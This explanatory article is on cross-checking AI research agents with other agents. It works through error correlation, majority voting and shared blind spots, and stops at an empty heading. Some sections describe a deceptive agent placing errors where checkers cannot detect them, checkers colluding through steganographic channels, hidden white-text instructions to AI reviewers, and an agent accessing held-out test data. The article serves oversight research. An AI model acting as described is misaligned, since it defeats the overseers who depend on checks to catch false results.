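# Checking one untrusted AI agent's research with another

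## What it means to check one AI agent's research with another

AI agents are language models that use tools, such as a web browser and a programming environment, to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some now do research by collecting data, running analyses and writing papers. People can check that work by giving it to a second agent, which tries to reproduce the result or find flaws in it. The second agent works far faster than a human expert, but people don't know whether they can trust it either. The practical question is when such a check saves human effort without letting more false results through.

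On January 3, 2026, Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, released a paper that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had produced in less than an hour. The paper extended a 2020 study Hall had co-written on whether mailing every voter a ballot helps the Democrats. The study compared counties in California, Utah and Washington that adopted the policy at different times, and Claude Code added the elections from 2020 to 2024. In an audit dated January 8, Graham Straus, a doctoral student at UCLA, collected the new data again by hand and redid the analysis.

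Straus and Hall (2026) report in *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* that Claude Code matched the original estimates exactly. But it left out races for governor and senator in Utah and Washington, and it dated one Californian county's adoption of the policy a year early. These errors changed the main estimate little, from 0.4 percentage points of extra Democratic vote share in Straus's version to 0.3 in Claude Code's. The definition of which counties were covered had a larger effect. Under a separate law, California mailed ballots to all voters from 2020, and when Straus counted every Californian county as covered from that year, the estimate rose to 0.9 points.

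In an interview with Grossmann (2026), *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?*, Hall loosely guessed that the extension would have taken 100 hours by hand. A second agent could attempt the same job in about the time the first one took. Hall had asked other AI systems to review the paper, and by early February none had found the missing races or the misdated county. This is anecdotal evidence about the models available that winter. Hall had not tested them exhaustively, and he gave them only general instructions to check carefully because he did not want to point them to errors he already knew about.

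The imbalance grows with the volume of output. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) told groups of commercial coding agents to make progress in six areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The agents wrote 1,699 pages of drafts, plus notes for further papers, within a few weeks on subscriptions costing $800 a month. The researchers estimate that a full review would take them months. They already depend on AI checkers, having instructed the agents to submit every result to a new agent with no memory of the work.

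### Why new research is costly to check

A new research finding has no answer key, and the nearest substitute is a person who has spent months on the same question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. They then asked researchers who wrote the original papers to grade the results, and the graders rejected both of the agent's papers. Grading at that depth took days of work by experts on the exact question, so the experiment covered only two papers.

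Working code does not show that an analysis's conclusion is correct either. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that every failed software test eliminates a wrong program, so repeated testing converges on a correct one. An analysis of existing data has no such test, because the code runs equally well under many defensible choices of sample, weighting and control variables. Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same American health survey and opposite goals. The agent told to find a link between vitamin D and depression found that scores on a depression questionnaire were 0.045 points lower for every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood serum (p = 0.0006). The other agent, told to find no link, found none (p = 0.855).

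The two analyses disagree less than the p-values suggest. On the same scale, the second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was less precise, and its results are compatible with the first agent's even though the two agents drew opposite conclusions, which a reader of only one paper could not know.

Mathematics is partly exempt because a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks each step of a formal proof, can confirm that a formal statement follows from its assumptions. But as Gusev and Bernal Neira point out, someone must still compare that statement with the claim the author meant to prove.

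Checkers often lack records as well. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) use the term "verification gap" for when an agent can finish a research task but outsiders cannot verify its claims. They screened 125 publications, identified 24 runnable research systems, and recorded what each system's developers had made public.

| What the developers disclosed | Systems (of 24) | Share |
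|---|---|---|
| Code | 20 | 83% |
| Prompts | 17 | 71% |
| How they selected the reported result | 16 | 67% |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 | 38% |
| Any method of checking novelty | 9 | 38% |

A random seed fixes the chance elements of a run so that someone else can repeat it, and an execution trace is the log of what the agent did. Most developers publish the program, but most leave out what a checker needs to establish how it led to the reported result. The figures are rough, partly because one person did the main coding. A second coder, who worked from abstracts alone on a sample of ten systems, agreed with the first in 90% of cases about released artifacts but in only 60% about novelty checks and selection. Ding and colleagues also did not test whether the released repositories run, so the share of systems that a checker could rerun may be lower than the table suggests.

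### Rerunning, replication and critique

A cross-check is any use of a second AI system to test a first system's research result. There are three kinds, which differ mainly in what the second system can see.

The check that takes the least work is to rerun the same code on the same data. The second agent runs the released code and compares the output with the numbers in the paper. It will find missing files, code that crashes, and tables that do not match the output, but not mistakes in the data or the design, because the rerun repeats them. Rerunning Claude Code's election analysis, for example, would give 0.3 points again, with the same races missing.

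A mismatch does not prove an error. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) lists other reasons a check can give a different answer when the original research called a language model: developers change models without notice, outputs vary at random, small changes in a prompt affect the output, and researchers leave settings undocumented.

Replication means redoing the research from the question or the method, then comparing the results. The second agent should see the question, and perhaps the method, but not the first agent's data or answer. Replication can expose invented data, mistakes in data collection, and results that depend on one fragile choice. Straus's audit was a replication by a human. His dataset had 2,609 observations and Claude Code's had 2,376, and comparing the two race by race showed what was missing.

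Replication cannot expose a flaw that both attempts share. Straus at first gave the misdated county the same wrong year as Claude Code did, because the official website was confusing. If he had stopped there, both attempts would have produced the same false date.

Disagreement between replications is also hard to interpret. In the vitamin D case, a checker who compared conclusions would report a failed replication, and one who compared confidence intervals would not, so somebody has to choose the rule beforehand. Results may also disagree because the replicator is weak. One agent that Kirgis and colleagues tested was looking for ways to detect that a model's input data had changed. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked and concluded that none exist, which the human grader called "a huge leap". Replication takes a lot of work, too, since the second agent has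 to redo everything the first one did.

Critique means reading the finished work and its records to look for flaws. A critic can question things that a replicator takes for granted, such as whether the comparison is fair or the conclusion follows from the evidence. But a critic can miss what the authors left out, such as an election omitted from a table or an abandoned analysis that the paper never mentions.

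How much a critic can find depends on how much of the record it gets. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research system that saves every step, along with "audit agents" that search the archive. They inserted errors into research and asked people to find them. The proportion of findings that matched an inserted error was nine times as high among participants with an audit agent as among those with only the paper and the code. Participants with an audit agent had both the records and AI help, so the comparison can't separate the two effects, and it comes from the system's own developers. But the audit agents also found a fault that nobody had planted, which was that the research agent had gained access during model development to test data meant only for the final evaluation.

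### How to score a checker

A checker's miss rate is the share of wrong results that it passes, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct results that it flags. Suppose an agent delivers 100 results, 20 of them wrong, to a checker with a miss rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 10%. The checker flags 14 of the wrong results and passes six. It also flags eight of the 80 correct ones. If human experts then judge all 22 flagged results correctly, only the six wrong results that the checker passed remain accepted, so the residual error is 6% of all results.

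Verification cost is the human time, computing and money needed to reduce the error among accepted results to a stated level. In this example, it includes the computing used by the checker and the time experts spend reviewing 22 results instead of 100. If six wrong results are too many, the experts must also review some of the unflagged results.

A low miss rate means little when the false alarm rate is unknown. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The human graders also rejected both papers, but a program that rejects everything would have matched them too. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that, without a good paper in the sample, they cannot tell whether the reviewer is accurate or would reject any paper.

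### Honest error and deliberate deception

Every fault described above could be an honest mistake. Kirgis and colleagues looked for deliberate deception by reading the raw model calls and all the code that the agents had committed. They found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. If anything, the agents dropped marketable claims in favour of negative results. This is mildly reassuring, but it covers only a handful of runs, and people had to read the logs closely to establish it.

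A model is untrusted if its developers cannot rule out that it would deliberately mislead them. An untrusted model may still be honest, because the term describes what the developers know. A trusted checker is a model, usually a weaker one, that its overseers have good reason to believe will not deliberately mislead them.

The distinction matters because a deceptive agent can choose where to put the error. It can pick the step that a checker is least likely to repeat, a dataset that few others can obtain, or a definition that looks like a judgement call, and then write a log to match. A miss rate measured on accidental errors, or on errors that experimenters inserted, may therefore be a poor guide to how often a checker would miss a deceptive agent's errors. Humans have already tried to manipulate AI reviewers. Hall told Grossmann about researchers who used white text on a white background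 to hide instructions to write a positive review.

An agent can also mislead without a single false statement. Either of the vitamin D analyses, published alone, would do so by omission.

If the checker is also untrusted, its verdict is open to the same doubt. It could deliberately pass a false result, or flag sound results until the experts run out of time.

### What the method depends on

Checking one untrusted agent with another depends on three conditions.

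The two agents must not tend to make the same mistakes, because the second agent's agreement is evidence for a result only if that agent would probably notice a wrong one. Models may have correlated errors, meaning that they err on the same items more often than their separate error rates would predict. A second opinion then removes less error for the same money. This concern is most obvious within a model family, meaning models from one developer or built on one base model. For this reason, Gusev and Bernal Neira had one developer's agents check work produced with another developer's agents. The usual measure for a panel is its effective number of votes, which is the number of independent checkers that would provide as much information.

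The author agent and the checker must not collude. Collusion is two or more AI systems acting together against the interests of the people overseeing them. A colluding checker sees an error and passes the result anyway, unlike a checker that misses the error because it shares the author's blind spot. The two agents might coordinate through a covert channel, a way of passing information that an overseer reading the messages does not notice. Hiding such information in ordinary text is called steganography.

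When two agents contradict each other, a person, a trusted checker or a decisive test must also be able to establish which of them is right. Straus could settle the date of the Californian county because he found a press release about the county's vote. No such document exists for vitamin D and depression, where Fa and Culjak would require new experiments. If settling a dispute takes an expert as long as checking the original result, the second agent has saved no time on that result.

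## How much a second checker can lower error and cost

Suppose a human expert can settle any dispute correctly but costs fifty times as much as an AI check. Any remaining errors are then in claims the expert never sees, which makes the errors easy to count.

The agent from the earlier example delivers 100 claims, 20 of them wrong. Each AI checker has a miss rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 10%. An AI check costs 2 units and a human check costs 100. Humans check only flagged claims. These numbers are illustrative.

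### One checker, then two

With a single checker, as before, humans review 22 of every 100 claims, eight of them false alarms, and the residual error is 6%. The cost per claim is 2 for the AI check plus 0.22 × 100 for human review, or 24. If humans checked every claim, the cost would be 100 per claim and no error would remain.

With a second checker, a claim goes to the humans if either checker flags it. We assume that the verdicts are independent given whether the claim is right, so the second checker misses 30% of the wrong claims regardless of the first one's verdict. Both then miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the wrong claims, which is 1.8 of the 20, and the humans review the other 18.2. A correct claim passes both checkers with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so 15.2 of the 80 correct claims draw at least one false alarm. In total, the humans review 33.4 claims. The cost is 4 + 33.4 = 37.4 per claim,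 and the residual error is 1.8%.

The second AI check itself accounts for only 2 of the extra 13.4. Humans reviewing additional false alarms account for 7.2.

Two real checkers will probably not be independent. If each misses a wrong claim with probability m, and their verdicts on wrong claims have correlation r, then

P(both miss) = m² + r × m(1 − m).

With a correlation of 0.5, both checkers miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5% of the wrong claims, or 3.9 of the 20. The second checker now misses 65% of the wrong claims that the first one missed. By the same formula, 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 85.5% of correct claims pass both checkers, so at least one checker wrongly flags 11.6 of the 80. The humans review 16.1 wrong claims and 11.6 correct ones. The cost is 4 + 27.7 = 31.7 per claim, and the residual error is 3.9%.

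Correlation therefore cuts the bill by 5.7 but more than doubles the error. Someone who saw only the invoices and the flags would prefer the correlated pair. Of the saving, 3.6 is real and comes from false alarms that now fall on the same claims. The other 2.1 is saved only because humans no longer see, and so don't review, some of the wrong claims.

A fair comparison holds the residual error fixed. Suppose humans must also review randomly chosen unflagged claims until only 1.8% of all claims are wrong but still accepted.

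| Arrangement | Bill per claim | Residual error | Bill per claim to reach 1.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI checker | 0 | 20% | 91.0 |
| One checker | 24.0 | 6% | 78.6 |
| Two checkers, correlation 0 | 37.4 | 1.8% | 37.4 |
| Two checkers, correlation 0.5 | 31.7 | 3.9% | 70.6 |
| Two checkers, correlation 1 | 26.0 | 6% | 80.6 |

At equal error, the correlated pair costs nearly twice as much as the independent pair. Compared with a single checker, the correlated pair saves only 8 per claim, while the independent pair saves 41.

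Whether a second checker is worth buying also depends on how much damage a wrong claim does. An independent second checker costs about 319 for each additional wrong claim it catches (1,340 for 4.2 claims), and one with a correlation of 0.5 costs about 367 (770 for 2.1). If each accepted error does damage worth 350, only the independent checker saves more than it costs, even though the correlated one costs less in total.

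Whether correlation between checkers raises or lowers error and cost depends on the rule for sending claims to humans. If both checkers must flag a claim before a human sees it, an independent pair costs 14.6 and leaves 10.2% error, while a pair with correlation 0.5 costs 20.3 and leaves 8.1%. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, prove the general pattern for a model in which all checkers share one hidden influence. Correlation reduces the number of errors caught when one flag is enough, and increases false alarms when every checker must flag. As the correlation approaches 1, the results of every rule approach those of a single checker.

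*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) measures a check by how much a pass multiplies the odds that a claim is correct. Before any check, those odds are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. A correct claim passes one checker 90% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds by three, to 12 to 1. A second independent pass multiplies them by three again, to 36 to 1. With a correlation of 0.5, the second pass multiplies them by only about 1.5.

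### When two agents reach the same answer

A replicator produces its own answer, and the check is whether the two answers match. Let each agent be wrong with probability e, and let c be the chance that two wrong answers coincide. If the agents' errors are independent, both are wrong with probability e × e, and therefore

P(both wrong and agree) = e² × c.

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two wrong agents always match and c is 1. If each agent has an error rate of 20%, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so about 5.9% of the matching pairs are wrong. If the question instead asks for a detailed result, and two wrong answers coincide once in a hundred times, the agents agree on a wrong answer in only 0.04% of cases, and about 0.06% of the matching pairs are wrong. Agreement on a detailed result is therefore much stronger evidence than agreement on yes or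 no. Asking for detail adds little work for humans, who have to settle about 36 mismatches per hundred questions instead of 32.

Larger groups also benefit when their wrong answers differ. *Cognitive Cells (2026)* points out that on open-ended tasks the correct answer can win the most votes even when most agents are wrong, because the wrong agents split their votes.

But c can be large even when many answers are possible, and a common source can push it towards 1. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A c of 0.87 would reduce the 4% of shared falsehoods only to 3.5%. Similarly, a Californian county could have adopted postal voting in any of many years, yet Straus and Claude Code at first settled on the same wrong one, Straus because the official website was confusing.

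Shared sources also break the formula's other assumption. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, both agents are wrong in 12% of cases instead of 4%. The 12% comes from the formula for two checkers, with e in place of m.

The rule for what counts as a match also affects c. Numerical results seldom agree to the last digit, so someone has to set a tolerance, and a wide tolerance lets more pairs of wrong answers match. In the election study, the estimates of 0.4 and 0.3 percentage points would match under a tolerance of a tenth of a point, but comparing the datasets behind them would reveal a difference of 233 observations. Comparing intermediate results as well as the main result makes wrong answers less likely to match by chance, but it also produces more mismatches between defensible analyses, which a human then has to sort out.

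### Condorcet's jury theorem

With more than two checkers, sending humans every claim that gets at least one flag soon becomes expensive. Ten independent checkers would raise at least one false alarm on 65% of correct claims, and the cost would reach 92 per claim, almost as much as having humans check everything.

A majority vote limits false alarms. If three independent checkers vote and humans see only the claims that at least two of them flag, the cost is 23.9 and the residual error is 4.3%. This costs slightly less than using one checker and leaves less error.

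Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is the classic result on majority votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a group choosing between two options, one of them correct, where each voter independently has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. If each voter errs 20% of the time, the majority errs 10.4% of the time with three voters, 2.0% with nine, and 0.04% with 25.

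Voters who never communicate may still not be independent, because the same evidence, concepts or circumstances can lead them to err together. Secret ballots do not remove these common causes, and neither does running each AI checker in a separate session. Two checkers may have learned from the same textbooks and may be reading the same ambiguous description of a dataset.

### The effective number of votes

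Correlation limits how much a larger panel can help. Suppose that k checkers each err with probability e. The share of the panel that errs varies from claim to claim, and for independent checkers the variance of that share is e(1 − e)/k, so a larger panel is steadier. If each pair of checkers has correlation r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)r. The panel is then as steady as a smaller panel of independent checkers, whose size is the effective number of votes:

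effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

As k grows, this number approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Checkers on the panel | Effective votes, r = 0.1 | Effective votes, r = 0.3 | Effective votes, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, expanding a panel from ten checkers to a hundred adds less than a fifth of an effective vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the formula to real panels and finds that nine judges are worth about two independent votes. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) had already shown that dependent sources of numerical estimates are worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on their precision "tend to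 be remarkably low".

When the correlations differ between pairs, r is their mean, and the formula works best if the differences are small. The formula matches only the variance of the vote, so two panels with the same effective number of votes can have very different chances of reaching a wrong verdict, depending on how their errors cluster.

### A shared blind spot

Checkers' errors overlap most persistently when no checker can detect some of the wrong claims. Suppose every checker misses the same 17.6% of wrong claims, perhaps because they all learned the same mistaken rule, and each independently misses 15% of the rest. The average miss rate is still 30%, and the correlation between any two checkers' verdicts on wrong claims is still 0.5, so measurements on single checkers or pairs would match the earlier example.

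Two checkers leave a residual error of 3.9%, as before. A third lowers it to 3.6%, catching about one more wrong claim in every 320 claims. Adding more checkers cannot bring it below 3.5%, the share of all claims that are wrong and inside the blind spot. Three independent checkers would have left a residual error of 0.5%.

A shared blind spot also means that adding checkers can make a unanimous pass weaker evidence that a claim is correct. If false alarms are independent, ten checkers all pass a correct claim only 35% of the time and a wrong claim 17.6% of the time. A unanimous pass from ten checkers therefore about doubles the odds that the claim is correct, while a pass from a single checker triples them. With seventeen or more checkers, a unanimous pass is evidence against the claim, because a correct claim would probably have drawn at least one false alarm. Li and Hai note that unanimous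 approval can be weaker evidence when verdicts correlate more on bad cases than on good ones.

Pairwise measurements cannot show whether such a floor exists. The same miss rate and correlation also fit a beta distribution, in which wrong claims range smoothly from almost always caught to almost always missed. Ten checkers would then leave 1.3% error instead of 3.5%, and further checkers would keep lowering it. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that for three or more models, the pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail together. That joint failure rate caps the accuracy of any method that chooses among the models' answers, because it cannot choose a correct answer that no model gave. Estimating the rate requires running the whole panel on problems with known answers and counting the cases in which every model fails.

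With majority votes, the error floor includes claims that some checkers judge correctly, because a large panel reaches the wrong verdict on any claim that would mislead more than half of such checkers. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a version of the jury theorem that allows for this. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the shared evidence favours the truth, plus half of any cases in which it favours neither side. This limit is normally below 1.

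### The worst case for a large panel

The average error rate e and the pairwise correlation r limit how often a majority can fail. Let Q be the proportion of all possible checkers that would err on a given claim. Q varies from claim to claim, with a mean of e and a variance of r × e(1 − e), which is the covariance between two checkers' errors. A very large panel fails when Q is above one half, and Q's mean and variance limit how often that can happen.

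The one-sided Chebyshev inequality, also called Cantelli's inequality, gives the answer. With v standing for the variance of Q and e below one half,

P(majority wrong) ≤ v / (v + (½ − e)²).

For an error rate of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.1, v is 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.016 and (½ − e)² is 0.09, so the bound is 0.016/0.106, or about 15%. If checkers are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are only weakly correlated, a vote among any number of them could still be wrong on about 15% of claims.

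*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed forum note about proofs that rely on independent evidence, derives this bound. The derivation is sound and agrees with a theorem that Wu, Masegosa and colleagues (2021), in *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote*, trace to work from 2007. Two of the note's other claims need correcting: that the bound is always attainable, and that the worst case is a blind spot in which every checker fails together.

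At an error rate of 20%, the bound is attainable only for correlations up to 0.375. Above that, a cruder limit is lower. Wu and colleagues give this limit as twice the average error rate, which is 40% here, and it applies at any correlation.

For a given error rate and correlation, a large panel does worst when a shared weakness misleads a bare majority of the checkers on many claims. A bare majority is enough for a wrong verdict, so the same correlation can produce wrong verdicts on more claims. The panel does much better under the failure the note describes, a blind spot that disables every checker, which would make it fail on only 2.4% of claims.

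| How errors cluster (error rate 0.2, correlation 0.1) | Share of claims a very large panel gets wrong |
|---|---|
| As if the panel were ten independent votes | 2.0% |
| All checkers fail together on some claims | 2.4% |
| One shared influence that follows a bell curve | 2.7% |
| Barely half of the checkers fail on some claims | 15.1% |

The bell-curve figure uses Li and Hai's model, in which each checker gives a claim a hidden score, partly shared with the other checkers, and approves the claim if the score passes a cutoff. The hidden scores are more strongly correlated than the resulting verdicts. Here, a verdict correlation of 0.1 requires a score correlation of about 0.19. Published studies report both kinds, but the formulas above use only the verdict correlation. For one set of 67 models, Chen obtains a correlation of 0.53 from the right-or-wrong results and 0.78 from the hidden scores.

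The 15% case is the easiest to defend against, because almost half of the panel dissents on those claims. If humans reviewed every claim on which more than a fifth of the panel disagreed with the majority, a wrong verdict would get through only when at least four-fifths of the checkers erred. That can happen on at most 4.3% of claims, by Cantelli's inequality. The drawback is that humans would have to review every such split vote, including those on which the majority was right.

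All of this requires an estimate of the correlation. For questions with two possible answers, *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2015) states the same bound in terms of how often the voters err and how often they disagree. An overseer can measure disagreement without knowing the right answers. Two independent checkers with a 20% error rate disagree on 32% of claims, and with a correlation of 0.1 they disagree on 28.8%. But two independent checkers with a 17.5% error rate would disagree about as often. Slightly overestimating the error rate therefore makes independent checkers look correlated, and slightly underestimating it can hide a real correlation. Someone still has to measure the error rate on claims with known answers.

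### When the author chooses its errors

Every figure so far assumes that the checkers face errors like those they were tested on. Aksu states this condition explicitly, saying that the multiplier on the odds holds only if the checker's mistakes are independent of the generator (the agent that wrote the claim), given whether the claim is correct.

An average miss rate depends on the mix of errors. In the blind-spot example, the 30% miss rate is a weighted average of 100% for the 17.6% of wrong claims inside the blind spot and 15% for the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly expresses a voter's competence as an average over kinds of cases, weighted by how often each kind occurs. A generator that can choose which errors to make can change these weights, and therefore the average miss rate.

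Suppose the agent still gets 20 claims in 100 wrong but takes half of those errors from the blind spot. The correlated pair of checkers then leaves 10.2% residual error instead of 3.9%, and the cost falls from 31.7 to 25.4. If all the errors come from the blind spot, the residual error is 20%, the same as with no checking, the cost falls to 15.6, and the humans review only false alarms. A pass from one checker even lowers the odds that a claim is correct, from 4 to 1 to 3.6 to 1, because correct claims sometimes fail the check and wrong ones never do. Yet a new test of the checkers on ordinary errors would still show a 30% miss rate.

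Even an honest agent that revises its work until a checker stops objecting will be left with the errors that the checker can't detect. Each round of revision makes the remaining errors less like a random sample of the agent's errors. Training an agent to earn a checker's approval could have the same effect.

A deceptive generator could also build up a clean record before it exploits a shared weakness, according to the forum note. An overseer who estimates the miss rate from past work would then be measuring the period in which the generator behaved well.

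The checker's miss rate for the kind of error it misses most often is a safer figure than its average miss rate. Multiplying that rate by the share of claims that are wrong gives an upper limit on the share that are wrong and go undetected, whatever mix of errors the generator produces. The limit covers only the kinds of error that testers thought of and tested.

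## How often different models make the same mistakes

The calculations so far used an assumed value for the correlation between checkers. Researchers measure it by giving several systems the same tasks and counting how often they fail on the same task. Software engineers did this with human programmers decades before it was possible with AI agents.

### Separately written programs

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. All the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority output. Some engineers also proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many inputs and accepting every output on which they agreed, much as an overseer might accept a research result that two agents reached separately. Both ideas assume that independently written programs rarely fail on the same input.

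*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

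Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. Independent failures would have produced 127 such inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would most likely never have failed on the same input.

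About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked only one of these cases. The same mistake did not always make programs fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. This mistake made their programs fail between 71 and 206 times each, but it caused joint failures on only eight inputs.

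Knight and Leveson suggested that programmers may make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder for everybody, or because compilers and tests remove slips that only one programmer makes but leave misconceptions that many share. They doubted that the specification caused the shared mistakes, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. If testing does tend to leave shared misconceptions, the errors left after an AI agent debugs its own code are more likely to be ones that a second agent would also make.

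Some advocates of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. They had originally concluded only that programs did not fail independently on this one small problem, so a vote among them may be less reliable than theory predicts but may still be useful.

### The same test with coding agents

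Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They ran 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in five coding tools, and asked each model to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those programs made no errors on a million further inputs. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

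Using a different coding tool or programming language did little to prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. This was true of 65% of pairs from the same tool, 55% of pairs from different tools, and 55% of pairs in different languages.

Most of the failures come from one geometry problem. Two of the launch conditions require the smallest circle that contains three given points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form an obtuse triangle. But the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the initial tests never failed, so comparing any of them with a faulty program would have exposed the error.

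A human would have to decide whether some of the recorded failures count as mistakes. Two other conditions compare angles, and the specification does not make clear which of two equivalent angles a program should use. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro used a different one from the reference program, and rounding then produced different answers in borderline cases.

Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and took majority votes. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. However, one bad program accounted for more than half of all single-program failures, and the other two members of a group usually outvoted it. The remaining programs failed on 173 inputs on average. Voting therefore helps much less against failures that many programs share than against one program's own mistakes.

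### Wrong answers that coincide

Replication depends on c, the chance that two wrong answers match. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured c in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two leaderboards that publish many models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both models err | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
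|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Even unrelated models would make the same mistakes more often than if they chose wrong answers at random, because people who write multiple-choice questions include tempting wrong options. The differences between pairs of models are therefore more informative than the averages.

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and a shared base architecture added 7.6 points. On Helm, which often lacks information about architecture, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. These estimates hold the other measured features fixed.

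More accurate models also gave the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different developers and had different architectures. If both models in a pair are one standard deviation more accurate than average, their rate of agreement on wrong answers is about 5 points higher on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 13.5 points higher on Helm. An overseer who picks the best model from each of two developers may therefore get two models whose mistakes overlap more than expected.

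Brand names can also mislead because models from different companies may give the same wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that directly links the two models.

In another task, which required more judgement, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For a typical pair of models from different developers, one model's differences from a human's ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 with the other's. This figure is harder to interpret, because whenever the human gave an odd rating, all the models would seem to err together.

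### Similarity beyond accuracy

Neither overall agreement nor the agreement rate when both models err measures how often they err on the same question. Two accurate models will have high overall agreement even if their errors are unrelated. For example, if each is right 90% of the time, both will be right on 81% of questions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this by subtracting the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

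similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two models can agree by chance because both are right or because both are wrong and choose the same wrong option. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options. By chance, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, and they choose the same wrong option in a third of the cases where both are wrong. Chance agreement is therefore 65.3%. If the models actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is (0.800 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A similarity of 0 means that they agree no more often than independent models with the same accuracy, and 1 means that they always agree.

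An older measure, error consistency, uses the same correction but counts any two wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues count different wrong answers as disagreement. They also use the probabilities each model gives to the options instead of only its top choice, so two nearly undecided models that lean slightly toward different options aren't treated as opposites.

They then tested whether AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

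The pattern held for all nine judges and was not limited to related models. Even among models of equal accuracy, judges gave higher marks to those more similar to themselves, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. A cross-check is therefore likely to be more lenient if the checker resembles the author. The marks don't show how much of this leniency comes from accepting more wrong answers and how much from wrongly rejecting fewer right ones.

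Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and, like Kim and colleagues, found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. The two findings are not fully independent, since both teams used data from the same Hugging Face leaderboard, but Kim and colleagues also found the pattern on Helm.

### Panels of judges

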